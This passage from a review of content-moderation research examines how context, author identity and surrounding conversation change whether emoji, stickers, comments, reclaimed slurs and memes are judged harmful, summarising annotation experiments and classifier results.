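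Before the tagging began, experts removed stickers with offensive or insulting content. They had no chats to consult, so they could remove only stickers that looked offensive on their own.

### Emoji in offensive tweets

In *The Hidden Language of Harm*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied the emoji in 9,285 offensive tweets from 2019. Language models did most of the labelling. An older text classifier picked out tweets likely to be offensive, and GPT-4 then decided which were offensive and gave each emoji one or more of four roles: offensive in itself (like the middle finger), intensifying the offence, softening it, or unrelated to it.

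Few emoji were offensive in themselves. The most common emoji in the other three roles overlapped heavily, so the same emoji may make an insult worse in one tweet and milder in another. Even a heart-eyes smiley could make a tweet worse when it accompanied sexual harassment.

Zhou and colleagues then collected 1,000 tweets for each of the common emoji, offensive or not, and had GPT-4o mark the offensive ones. They sorted the emoji into three bands:

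- **High:** more than 30 per cent of the tweets were offensive. This band contains the middle finger, the pile of poo, the aubergine, the rat, the swearing face and the litter-bin sign.
- **Moderate:** 20 to 30 per cent were offensive. Most of these emoji express negative feelings.
- **Low:** less than 20 per cent were offensive. Most are positive or neutral.

The aubergine and the rat belong to food and animals, which are among the categories that people name most consistently. People can agree on what a rat looks like and still use it to call someone vermin. An emoji can also be in the high band even if nearly 70 per cent of the tweets containing it are inoffensive.

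These percentages resemble p, the share of a picture's uses that do harm, but are probably too high. An emoji counts even if it is unrelated to the offence in its tweet, and the definition of "offensive" includes swearing at nobody in particular. In one worked example that Zhou and colleagues gave to GPT-4o, a tweet swears about the heat and ends with a sad face, and the example answer classes the face as intensifying the offence. The automatic sorting has other oddities, such as a group of tweets about sleep and fatigue filed under violence and abuse.

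People judged the tweets only in the last part of the study, which tested a remedy. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify each tweet as offensive or not, identify the role of each emoji, suggest a milder replacement for any that carried or intensified the offence, and write a short justification. This procedure changed 7,142 of the 9,285 tweets without altering their words.

Twenty people then rated 200 of the tweets from 1 (not offensive) to 5 (extremely offensive). They saw three versions, mixed together: the original, one produced by the full procedure, and one produced by a single instruction to swap the emoji for milder ones. Two people rated each version. The average score fell from 3.00 for the originals to 2.58 after the full procedure, a statistically significant drop, but only to 2.94 after the single instruction. Ratings of how clear and natural the tweets were hardly changed.

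The benefit depended on the kind of offence. Scores fell by 0.94 points for racial and ethnic offence, 0.60 for violence and 0.38 for sexual content. For personal attacks they fell by only 0.05, even though the share of tweets in which raters saw a dehumanising emoji dropped by 13 percentage points. Changing the emoji in a tweet that called a group of politicians "dog doodoo" left its score at 4 because the insult was in the words. Most of the improvement came in tweets that were initially only mildly offensive.

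This study comes closer than the other emoji studies to testing harm, because it keeps the words fixed, changes the picture and has people rate the offence. It is good evidence that a small picture can make a message more offensive. Testing the monkey sticker would require the reverse experiment, in which the picture stays fixed and the conversation changes. The remedy also leaves out the conversation, because GPT-4o received the tweet but not the post it answered. If somebody replied to the footballer's photograph with only a monkey, GPT-4o would have to judge the monkey without seeing the photograph.

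### People who rate generated pictures

Companies that build image generators pay people to rate the pictures for safety, and use the ratings to train and test filters. *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) examines how such raters explain their ratings. The study used 1,000 generated pictures and their prompts, from a collection in which people had tried to make generators produce unsafe results. The 637 raters came from five ethnic groups and three generations, and each rated about 50 pictures. They left 5,372 optional comments, but a third of the raters never commented and 90 commented more than 20 times each, so the comments represent some raters much more than others.

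Raters had instructions to give priority to the picture, but many also judged the prompt. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is. Yikes". This matters for filters trained on such ratings because the recipient of a sticker never sees the prompt. A picture that looks bad to a rater because of its prompt may look innocent in the chat.

Raters also assumed context that the pictures didn't show. They took unidentified flags to be American and read a badly drawn face as a sign of pain. One rater wrote that most people would assume the red paint in a picture was blood. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety and picture quality are hard to separate in practice. A smudged mouth could make a generated monkey's grin look like a snarl, and raters might mark the picture as harmful for that reason alone.

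Each rater scored, from 0 to 4, how harmful the picture was to them and how harmful others would find it. Every group expected others to find more harm. White raters averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others, while Black raters averaged 1.09 and 1.23. Women gave higher scores than men for harm to themselves, 0.98 against 0.77. This difference hardly changed when the researchers removed the sexual and gender-related pictures, so reactions to pictures of women don't fully explain it.

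For one picture connected with the n-word, every Black rater chose "safe" and everybody else chose "unsafe". This is a single example, and the paper doesn't explain the split. But in a pool drawn from five ethnic groups, the majority label would be "unsafe", and a filter trained on that label would learn nothing about the disagreement. The question about "others" doesn't solve this, because raters could imagine anyone they liked, whereas a moderator has to judge the effect on a particular person, such as the footballer.

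According to the paper's abstract, guidelines influence which images raters flag. That may well be true, but the study can't show it because it doesn't compare different sets of guidelines. If anything, the comments show raters departing from their guidelines, for example when they judged the prompts. The researchers found no moral language in the instructions, yet 24 per cent of the comments contained some. That percentage is rough because GPT-4o classified the comments. When Wang and colleagues checked GPT-4o against human labels on Reddit posts, it found at most 42 per cent of the posts that expressed any given kind of moral concern.

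### When everyone understands the picture

A picture can do harm even when the sender and the recipient understand it the same way. The stranger who posts a monkey under the footballer's photograph means it as a racist insult, and the footballer takes it as one, so the gap between them would be zero by Miller and colleagues' measure. A wide gap may also do no damage, as when a grandmother sends a smirking face because she thinks it looks friendly and her grandson wonders what he has done. An average of such gaps therefore cannot be used to estimate p.

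Disagreement still matters for moderation, because a moderator may read an image differently from both the sender and the recipient. If two people looking at the same emoji disagree a quarter of the time on whether it is positive, neutral or negative, a moderator's first impression of a sticker is weak evidence of how the recipient took it. This is a reason to give weight to recipients' reports and to be careful with tests that treat one annotator's label as the truth.

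Researchers could measure context-dependent harm directly by putting one generated sticker into several conversations, changing only the sender, the recipient or the message before it, and asking raters whether the sticker was abusive. The raters would need to include people from the groups that such abuse targets. None of the studies here ran this kind of experiment, although researchers have run experiments on text comments that hide or show the preceding message.

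Even that experiment would record opinions about harm from people who don't suffer it. Miller and colleagues expected participants to spend about ten seconds on each rating, while the footballer may be looking at several hundred monkey emoji.

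## Experiments that show or hide the preceding message and the author

Researchers can use text comments to run the experiment that the sticker studies lacked. They can keep a comment's words fixed, show some raters the comment alone and others the comment with its parent (the message it answers), and count how many verdicts change. A rater who sees only the comment lacks the conversation, much as an image-only filter does.

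The analogy between comments and stickers is weak in two ways. First, comments usually carry some of their context, because writers name people, repeat a phrase or mention the topic. A monkey sticker contains none of these clues, so experiments on text probably understate how often context would change the verdict on a sticker. Second, people write most comments once, for one conversation, but send the same sticker in many. A text experiment can measure the share of comments whose verdict depends on context, but not p, the share of one picture's uses that do harm.

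### Wikipedia comments with and without the parent

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, took 250 random comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. They asked crowd workers whether each comment was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. One group saw only the comment, and another group also saw the comment it replied to and the discussion's title. Three people in each group judged every comment, and the label was their average score, rounded to yes or no. One of the paper's examples of a comment that is hard to judge alone is "Great argument!", which looks like praise but replies to a comment that calls someone "inherently stupid".

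Context changed 13 labels (5.2 per cent). Nine comments (3.6 per cent) were relabelled as toxic and four (1.6 per cent) as non-toxic. Because these changes partly cancelled out, the overall share of toxic comments rose only from 4.4 to 6.4 per cent.

Most comments are harmless with or without context, so the overall rate of 5.2 per cent understates how much the labels differ among toxic comments. Raters without context called 11 comments toxic, raters with context called 16 toxic, and only seven comments were in both groups. If the labels made in context are right, the raters without context had a recall of 44 per cent, and four of their 11 flags were wrong.

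These numbers are rough because different people judged the two versions, so some labels would have differed even if everyone had seen the same thing. A second group rating without context would have shown how much of the 5.2 per cent was ordinary disagreement, but the study did not include one.

### Why context did not help the early classifiers

Pavlopoulos and colleagues then collected labels for another 20,000 comments to train classifiers. Workers called 0.6 per cent of the 10,000 comments they saw alone toxic, compared with 1.5 per cent of the 10,000 they saw with context. Since the two sets contained different comments, nobody could count how many labels changed with context, but the higher rate is consistent with the smaller experiment.

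The researchers compared ordinary classifiers with versions that also read the parent comment, and tested them all against labels made in context. They measured the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, which is 50 per cent for random guessing. A classifier built on BERT, an early language model, reached 73.5 or 75.9 per cent without the parent, depending on its training labels. The versions that read the parent reached between 73.3 and 74.6 per cent. Perspective, Google's widely used service for scoring toxicity, rose from 79.3 to 81.9 per cent when the researchers added the parent to its input, but the gain was not statistically significant.

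Pavlopoulos and colleagues blame the rarity of context-sensitive comments. If only about one comment in 20 depends on its parent, a classifier has few examples to learn from, and getting those few wrong barely lowers its test score. Each test set also contained only about 30 toxic comments, too few to detect a modest gain. The researchers wanted to use one copy of BERT for the comment and another for the parent, but the two did not fit on their graphics processor.

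Rarity is less of an excuse with the monkey sticker, which is an ambiguous case every time.

### News comments and tweets

Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, made the same comparison with 10,000 comments from news sites. The comments already had labels from raters who had seen them alone, and five new raters judged each one with its parent comment. A comment's score was the share of its raters who called it toxic. With the parent shown, the score fell for 24.3 per cent of the comments and rose for 9.6 per cent. When the researchers turned the scores into yes-or-no labels, 5.3 per cent of the labels differed between the two conditions.

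That is almost exactly the Wikipedia rate, but most of the flips went the other way. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, reports that the original raters called 7.2 per cent of these comments toxic, while the raters who saw the parent called only 1.2 per cent toxic, so at least five in six of the original toxic labels disappeared. (Yue's figures imply a flip rate of at least 6 per cent, perhaps because the two papers treat tied votes differently.) Xenos and colleagues call the fall consistent with the 2020 study, but that study found a rise in both of its experiments. Some of the fall may also be unrelated to context, because the new raters could have been more lenient.

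A change of raters is a less likely explanation for the results in Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*. They re-examined about 8,000 tweets from a dataset by Menini and colleagues. The same pool of workers had rated every tweet twice, three months apart, and the second time they also saw one to five earlier tweets from the thread. The label changed for 12 per cent of the tweets, and 81 per cent of those changes were from toxic to harmless.

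One of the three authors then read all 1,070 changed tweets to find out why their labels had changed. In 55 per cent of them, the context was needed. In 21 per cent the first label was wrong regardless of context, in 10 per cent the second label was wrong, and in 14 per cent the tweet was unclear either way. By this count, context changed the label of about 6.6 per cent of all the tweets. That is one person's judgement, but neither of the other studies tried to separate the effect of context from rater error.

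| Study | Material | Labels that flipped | Main direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 Wikipedia comments | 5.2% | Towards toxic |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 news comments | 5.3% | Towards harmless |
| Anuchitanukul and colleagues | About 8,000 tweets | 12%, or 6.6% where context was needed | Towards harmless |

The direction probably depends on how the material looks without context. Wikipedia comments seldom look toxic on their own, so context can change few labels from toxic to harmless and many from harmless to toxic. The tweets contained more swearing. Anuchitanukul and colleagues found that when a tweet's label changed to harmless, the earlier tweets were usually neutral and the swear words were often there for emphasis. In one example, the writer curses snakes after a tweet reporting that a missing man was found inside a python. The methods also differed,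 because the Wikipedia raters who saw the parent comment had to say whether the parent was more or less toxic than the comment they were rating. This question was meant to make them read the parent, but it may also have made them look harder for toxicity.

If this explanation is right, context would mostly change verdicts on a cartoon monkey from harmless to harmful, because the image looks harmless on its own. With a sticker of a middle finger, context would more often change the verdict from harmful to harmless, because friends use rude gestures as jokes.

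Software may be able to predict which comments have to be judged together with the comment they reply to, known as the parent. Xenos and colleagues trained a BERT model to predict, from a comment alone, how much the parent would change the comment's score, and used it to pick 250 comments from about two million. By a looser standard than a changed label, 39.6 per cent of these comments depended on context, compared with 17.2 per cent of 250 random ones. A service could use such a model to decide when to read a conversation, which would reduce the loss of privacy in the earlier calculation, though not for monkey stickers.

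### Telling raters about the author

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, varied what raters knew about the writer. Paid workers rated 1,351 tweets. A program used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate whether it was in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them. One group of workers saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third group was told to consider the author's likely race directly.

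Workers who saw only the tweet said that 42.5 per cent of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1 per cent among workers who were also shown its dialect and 30.1 per cent among those who considered the author's race. The share that workers themselves found offensive fell from 26.9 to 18.0 per cent when they considered the author's race.

The experiment shows that beliefs about an author change verdicts, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Three-quarters of the workers described themselves as white, and Sap and colleagues note that some may have answered so as not to seem prejudiced. The workers also learned no independent fact about the author, because the program based its estimate on the words of the tweet.

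Classifiers can learn the same bias from their training labels. Sap and colleagues trained one on a widely used set of tweets that crowd workers had labelled. It classified 46 per cent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9 per cent of those in English more typical of white users.

### Reclaimed slurs

The author's identity matters even more with reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves as terms of pride or friendship. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, started with 109 tweets in which non-binary users had used a slur in a seemingly non-derogatory way. They made new versions by swapping in other slurs, and recruited six transgender and non-binary annotators. Annotators judged each version twice, once as if the author belonged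 to the group the slur targets and once as if the author did not. They considered 15.5 per cent of the posts harmful from an insider and 82.4 per cent from an outsider.

That difference is far larger than any found in the experiments with parent comments, but the design probably exaggerates it. The annotators followed a written definition that counted most kinds of harm, including the pejorative use of a slur, only if an outsider was responsible. Even so, identity did not determine every judgment. Insiders' posts were more likely to be harmful when they aimed the slur at somebody else, and outsiders' posts were less likely to be harmful when they quoted a slur or objected to one.

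Members of a group also disagree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 annotators from the communities concerned to judge 300 posts, each containing a slur against Black people, LGBTQ people or women. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When annotators decided whether a moderation system should report a post by an insider, alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20. For outsiders' posts containing the n-word, it was −0.06. Dorn and colleagues' annotators agreed much more, perhaps because they had a detailed definition to follow.

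Chance and colleagues also compared these answers with Perspective's scores, which don't depend on who the author is. For the n-word, the average gap between the score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.14 when they imagined an outsider as the author and 0.42 when they imagined an insider. Perspective therefore scores the n-word as if an outsider had written it. For the slur against women, the scores were slightly closer to the answers about insiders.

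### What a guess about identity is worth

A service seldom knows who is an insider. Dorn and colleagues point out that a short text often doesn't show whether its author is one, and dialect is an unreliable clue because many Black Americans do not write in African American English.

Guessing an author's group can reduce a service's errors even if some guesses are wrong. Suppose insiders and outsiders each write half of the posts, Dorn and colleagues' percentages apply, and every post is either harmful or harmless. If the service allowed everything, it would be wrong about 49 per cent of the posts, and blocking everything would be slightly worse. If it knew each author's group and allowed only insiders' posts, it would be wrong about 17 per cent. If it guessed the group correctly 80 per cent of the time, it would be wrong about 30 per cent.

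That calculation assumes nobody is trying to fool the service. An abuser who learns that insiders have more freedom can write "us", imitate the dialect or use somebody else's photograph. If every outsider passed as an insider, the service would allow all of the outsiders' abuse. It would also still block a fifth of insiders' posts because it wrongly guessed that they came from outsiders.

The target of the slur is a safer clue. Chance and colleagues found that whether a slur was aimed at the writer was one of the features most closely associated with annotators' decisions about reporting. A moderator can often tell the target from the words, without guessing anyone's race. With a monkey sticker, the moderator would need the words of the surrounding messages.

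### Language models that read the parent

The classifiers of 2020 and 2021 are now outdated. A current language model can read a comment and its parent as ordinary text, with no special design. *ModelCitizens* (2025), for example, uses a prompt with separate places for the context, the statement and a reply. However, *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) notes that most existing systems classify isolated comments and that using the conversation is "still not the norm".

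Even the older evidence was mixed. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists studies in which context raised F1 by 2 to 6 points, and others in which it had no effect or made performance worse. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct, and is high only when both are high.

The choice of test material explains some of the disagreement. On Menini and colleagues' tweets, the best context-aware model that Anuchitanukul and colleagues built raised F1 only from 0.403 to 0.413. On Reddit posts that annotators had marked as needing context to be recognised as abusive, the best model raised it from 0.562 to 0.681. Every post in that set was abusive, so those scores correspond to a rise in recall from 39 to 52 per cent. A model could achieve that just by flagging more posts, but the same model also did slightly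 better on the full Reddit collection, which included harmless posts. Xenos and colleagues found a similar pattern with Perspective. Its errors shrank when it was given the parent comment, but only on comments whose scores had changed noticeably in context.

*Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) reports that classifiers judged Twitter replies substantially better when they were also given the content of the tweet being replied to, while data about the accounts did not help. But most of the labels came from Perspective, so the classifiers learned to predict another program's scores, which may differ from how people would judge the exchange.

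Yue's much larger test is less encouraging. Seven language models labelled comments from the same news sites that Xenos and colleagues used, with and without the parent comment. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, labelled 1.25 million comments. Without the parent, it called 22 per cent of them toxic, while human raters called 7.6 per cent toxic. Many of its mistakes were on comments that contained "you". It flagged 12 per cent of harmless comments with no "you" or related word, but 51 per cent of those with four or more such words. It called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

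Showing Haiku the parent message did not reduce this error, though it should have helped because replies naturally address the person they answer. According to the human labels, toxicity falls slightly from one level of replies to the next, but Haiku's labels made it appear to rise. Among replies, the gap between the two trends grew from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level when Haiku saw the parent.

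The models also responded to the parent comment differently from people. When human raters judged comments alone, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.48 times as likely to be rated toxic as a reply to a harmless one. Showing the parent raised this ratio to 3.36 for human raters but lowered it for all seven language models.

These figures measure trends across whole threads, not how many individual verdicts the parent corrected. Yue also did not test the strongest current models. But the results suggest that a filter given the chat around a sticker might treat the act of replying as a sign of hostility. That would be a problem because most stickers in a chat are replies.

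So the early null result holds only in part. Context helps a classifier on cases that depend on it, but averaging over random comments can hide the gain. A language model given the parent comment can also still misjudge the reply.

### Language models and reclaimed slurs

Dorn and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral a set of posts and told them whether an insider had written each one. On insiders' posts, none of the models had an F1 score above 0.39. Adding four worked examples with explanations raised LLaMA 2's score to 0.53, but only 40 per cent of the posts it then flagged were harmful. All three models are now several generations old.

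In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general language models and four moderation systems on the 300 posts that Chance and colleagues had collected. They compared each system's verdicts with the annotators' majority view of whether the slur was reclaimed. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30, and nearly all the scores for the n-word were negative. WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

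Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt helped some models and made others worse. The F1 score of Google's ShieldGemma rose most, from 0.45 to 0.64, after Chance and Chang added a line to its policy permitting reclaimed language. It also became more lenient towards derogatory posts, but by a smaller amount.

The low agreement is partly a problem with using the annotators' judgments as the standard. The annotators agreed with each other no better than chance on whether uses of the n-word were reclaimed, so their majority judgment is a poor test of whether a model is right. They also assumed that an insider wrote the post, while the longer prompts, as Chance and Chang describe them, gave the models definitions but not the author's identity. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old, so newer ones may do better.

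None of these experiments gave models or human raters information about whether the two people knew each other. In the example of the two brothers, a parent comment would not reveal the family nickname, so a model that interpreted every word of the thread correctly could still classify the sticker as an insult.

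## Tests of meme classifiers with and without the surrounding post

Memes are reused images, usually with words on them, that people adapt and repost. Researchers have built many collections of memes to test whether software can recognise hate, but most contain only the memes. *MemeReaCon* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 earlier collections. Only two include the posts in which the memes appeared, and both test whether software can explain memes, not whether it can detect hate.

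### Harmless versions of hateful memes

Much of this research goes back to the Hateful Memes Challenge, a contest that Facebook launched in 2020 with more than 10,000 newly made memes. It had 3,173 participants, according to *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020), which describes the third-placed entry. Three annotators rated each meme as hateful, not hateful or unclear. For the hateful ones, the researchers then added "benign confounders", the term used in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) for versions of a meme with the smallest change to the picture or the words that makes it harmless.

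*Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) gives the example of the caption "love the way you smell today", which is hateful only with a picture of a skunk. The meme would be harmless if the picture showed roses instead, or if the caption under the skunk were "a skunk in the grass".

The skunk appears in one hateful meme and one harmless one, so its p is one half, the value at which an image-only filter does worst. A text-only filter has the same problem with "love the way you smell today". A model has to combine the picture and the words to classify every version correctly.

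According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), 40 per cent of the memes in one test set were hateful only when their image and words were combined, and another 40 per cent were harmless versions of such memes. A further 10 per cent were hateful because of one part alone, nearly always the words, and the remaining 10 per cent were random harmless memes. Early models classified about 65 per cent of the memes correctly, far fewer than people did.

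The harmless versions may also have given models a shortcut. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) notes that most of the hateful memes were made harmless just by changing the text to describe the picture. A model could gain some accuracy by learning that plain descriptions are harmless, without understanding the insults.

The contest leaves out the thread. Each meme has its words printed on it, so everyone who receives the file sees both the picture and the words, and the annotators could label it once. The monkey sticker has no words, and the same file can be harmful in one chat and harmless in another. The contest is still useful by analogy, because the message before a sticker can also change what the picture means, but it can't show whether a model would use words outside the file.

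### Memes from other platforms, and emoji

A classifier that does well on one collection of memes may do poorly on another. In *Feels Bad Man*, Jennifer, Tahmasbi and colleagues (2022) trained one of the contest's strongest models on Facebook's memes and tested it on 1,751 memes from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. The model caught 24 per cent of the hateful memes, and only 54 per cent of its flags were correct, which implies that it flagged about 15 per cent of the harmless ones. Its AUC, the chance of scoring a random hateful meme above a random harmless one, was 56 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

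Models trained on 4chan memes did far better on 4chan, with an AUC of 99 per cent and a recall of 93 to 96 per cent. Jennifer and colleagues conclude that Facebook's artificial memes don't represent real ones adequately. That is plausible, but the 4chan test may also have been easy, because the collection consisted of viral memes and variants of the same meme could have been in both the training and test data. Either way, a filter trained on old memes could fail in the same way on generated stickers, which don't look like the memes in either collection.

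Text classifiers have a related weakness with emoji. For *HATEMOJI*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) wrote 3,930 short test statements covering seven uses of emoji, such as replacing a threatening verb, standing for a group of people, or adding a disgusted face to a neutral sentence. For example, "My new manager is a woman" is harmless alone but hateful when followed by a disgusted face. Many of the hateful statements were paired with slightly changed versions, so "I hate" followed by a group might become "I hate pizza".

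Existing classifiers, including Perspective, did poorly on statements with emoji. Kirk and colleagues then had ten annotators write statements with emoji that would fool a classifier, retrained it on them, and repeated this three times. For each statement, the annotators also wrote a version with the opposite label by changing either the emoji or the words around it. The retrained models judged statements with emoji substantially better and still judged plain text well.

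This shows that software can learn how a small picture changes a sentence. But Kirk and colleagues wanted cases with only one correct answer, and replaced 119 that were ambiguous or unrealistic. If a test includes a monkey emoji but not the photograph it was posted under, there is no single correct answer.

### What makes a meme hateful

*Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) proposes that a classifier look for two essential features of hateful memes. A hateful meme presupposes a judgement about who is good and who is bad, and it makes a false claim by either misdescribing the picture or promoting a stereotype.

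In the paper's example, a white police officer shakes hands with a Black child above the caption "good guy police officer, capturing them young". The caption presupposes that the officer is good and that "them" are bad, misdescribes a friendly handshake as a capture, and relies on the stereotype that Black people are criminals. A meme with the value judgement but no false claim may just express a legitimate opinion about policing. If it has only the false claim, it may be dark humour, as when a meme describes an erupting volcano as handing out baked potatoes.

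The monkey sticker fits this account only if the whole exchange counts as the meme. Under the footballer's photograph, the sticker presupposes that Black people are less than human and falsely likens the player to an animal. The sticker from the zoo does neither. Calling a brother "monkey" is also literally false, but the nickname doesn't presuppose that he is worth less, so the account correctly classes it as harmless. Because the sticker file has no words and no target, a classifier that looked for the two features only in the file would find neither in any of the chats.

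The post that mocks the abusers is harder to classify. It repeats their presupposition and their false claim in order to reject both, so a classifier would also have to work out whether the sender agrees with them. Some hate doesn't seem to make a claim. Kirk and colleagues' test statements include threats, and a call to kill a group of people asserts nothing that could be false. If a defender of the account replies that a threat falsely presupposes that the group deserves to die, then the false claim is the presupposition itself, and the account has one feature instead of two.

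To test the account, the researchers built a classifier around it, called SHIELD. On Facebook's memes, SHIELD reached an AUC of 87.5 per cent, compared with 81.8 for the best other system they tested. One part of SHIELD, a language model trained further on memes using the question "Are there false claims?", reached 86.7 per cent alone. Adding a second part, meant to capture presuppositions, raised the figure to 87.3, and a third, which links words to areas of the picture, raised it to 87.5. The presupposition part helped much more on memes about US politicians, where it raised the AUC from 60.6 to 71.7 per cent.

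Better scores are weak evidence for the theory, because a component can improve classification without detecting the thing it is named after. The presupposition component multiplies features of the picture by features of the words, and the result could reflect many kinds of relationship between the two besides presupposition.

### Looking up similar memes

If the context isn't in the file, a system has to get it from elsewhere. One source is a store of memes that people have already labelled. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning*, use CLIP, a model that turns both pictures and text into embeddings, and combine the two into one embedding for each meme. A hateful meme and its harmless version share a picture or a caption, so their embeddings are often close together and a classifier easily confuses them. Training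 separates them in three steps:

1. For each meme, the system finds the most similar meme with the same label.
2. It also finds the most similar meme with the opposite label, which is often a harmless version of the first, and adds other opposite-label memes from the same batch of training examples.
3. It adjusts the embeddings to bring the meme closer to the one with the same label and move it away from the others.

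The third step reduces the quantity

loss = −log [e^s⁺ ÷ (e^s⁺ + Σ e^s⁻)]

where s⁺ is the similarity to the same-label meme and each s⁻ is the similarity to an opposite-label one. The loss is small when s⁺ is much larger than every s⁻. The system adds this to the usual penalty for wrong verdicts.

After training, the system can classify a new meme by a vote among the most similar memes in its store. It adds the similarity of each hateful neighbour, subtracts the similarity of each harmless one, and classifies the new meme as hateful if the total is positive. For example, if two hateful neighbours have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 and a harmless one has 0.7, the total is 1.0, so the system classifies the meme as hateful.

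This training raised the AUC on Facebook's memes from 85.5 to 87.0 per cent and accuracy from 76.0 to 78.8 per cent when the system used an ordinary classifier at the end instead of the vote. With the vote, the AUC rose from 84.6 to 86.7 per cent. Moderators can also add new examples to the store without retraining the system. Mei and colleagues tested this by training the system on memes about Covid-19 and then giving it Facebook's labelled memes to look up. Its AUC on Facebook's test memes was 66.6 per cent, compared with 54.4 per cent without the special training, but still far below the score of a system trained on Facebook's memes.

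The monkey sticker's nearest neighbours would be other copies of it, some labelled as insults and some as harmless. A majority vote among them would make the same unavoidable mistakes as any other image-only filter.

Other systems look up background knowledge instead of labelled memes. *KID* (2026) reports improvements of 2.1 to 19.7 per cent over the best earlier methods across five collections in English, Chinese and Bengali. *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) reports the best results so far on three collections with a system that gathers knowledge about a meme before judging it. Background knowledge should help with symbols such as the red armband, but a moderator still wouldn't know from it who received the picture of the monkey.

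### Reading the discussion as a graph

The thread does contain some of that information. Hebert, Golab and Cohen (2023), in *Predicting Hateful Discussions on Reddit using Graph Transformer Networks and Communal Context*, represent a discussion as a graph, with a point for each comment and a line from each reply to the comment it answers. A version of BERT first turns each comment into an embedding. Graphormer, a network that other researchers designed to predict the properties of molecules, then updates each comment's embedding using all the others and their distances from it in the thread. Finally, the model predicts how hateful the discussion following each comment will be, on a scale from 0 to 4.

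Its average error, by a measure that penalises large mistakes heavily, was 1.07, compared with 1.49 for a graph model that reads only direct neighbours at each step. Both models therefore use some context, so the comparison is only between more and less of it. A formula, rather than a person, assigned the labels by combining users' votes with another classifier's hate scores for the comment, its parent and the replies below it. Since the surrounding comments helped to determine the label, a model that reads more of them has a built-in advantage.

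*Qualitative Analysis of a Graph Transformer Approach to Addressing Hate Speech* (Hebert, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a discussion among fans of a drag competition in which one person uses a reclaimed slur to praise an outfit. Two classifiers that read only the comment scored it 4 and 3 for hate, while a graph model that also read the discussion scored it 1. On a forum hostile to feminism, the graph model gave a comment calling feminism "cancerous" a 3, and the other two gave it 1 and 0. But in a political thread, the graph model gave high scores to comments that were closer to argument than to hate. The researchers chose these threads because they were interesting, so the examples don't show how often each result occurs.

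The drag discussion began with a photograph of the outfit, which the model couldn't process. Hebert, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Discussion Transformer*, added pictures. In their model, one network processes each comment's text and another processes any attached picture. The two exchange information through a small set of shared embeddings, and the graph network then updates one of these with information from the rest of the discussion. The model repeats this exchange several times, so its interpretation of a comment can change as it takes in the thread.

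The graph network also needs to know how two comments are related. Distance alone isn't enough, because the comment two levels above a reply and another reply to the same parent are both two steps away from it. The model therefore counts the steps up the thread (u) and down it (d) separately, and combines them as

position number = (u + d)(u + d + 1)/2 + min(u, d)

For the comment two levels up, u is 2 and d is 0, so the number is 3. For the other reply to the same parent, u and d are both 1, so the number is 4. But the formula gives the same number in both directions, so the number doesn't distinguish a message from its reply. If someone replies to a photograph with a picture of a monkey, the order matters, and the model would have to infer it from other clues.

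Hebert, Sahu and colleagues tested the model on 18,359 human-labelled comments from 8,266 Reddit discussions. It classified 88.0 per cent correctly, compared with 85.8 per cent for a BERT classifier trained on the same comments without any context. Without the pictures, the model's accuracy fell to 83.2 per cent, below that of the BERT classifier. The text of the thread alone therefore didn't help, much as the parent comment didn't help the early text classifiers.

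The overall gain was small because the discussion model corrected 161 of BERT's 385 mistakes on 2,717 test comments but made 103 new ones. Some of the new mistakes were hateful comments that it labeled as harmless because the rest of the thread was mostly neutral. A classifier could miss a single harmful image of a monkey in a friendly chat for the same reason.

Using more of the thread improved accuracy only up to a point. Accuracy was 86.6 per cent when the classifier could interpret each comment using others up to two steps away, 88.0 per cent with five steps and 87.0 per cent with no limit. A service that wants to protect privacy would lose little accuracy by leaving out distant messages.

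Only 424 of the labelled comments had a picture attached. Most of the pictures were elsewhere in the thread, often in the first post, so the model mainly used them to help interpret the words in a comment. This differs from the sticker problem, where a moderator has to work out what a picture means from the words that accompany it.

### Asking a model what the poster meant

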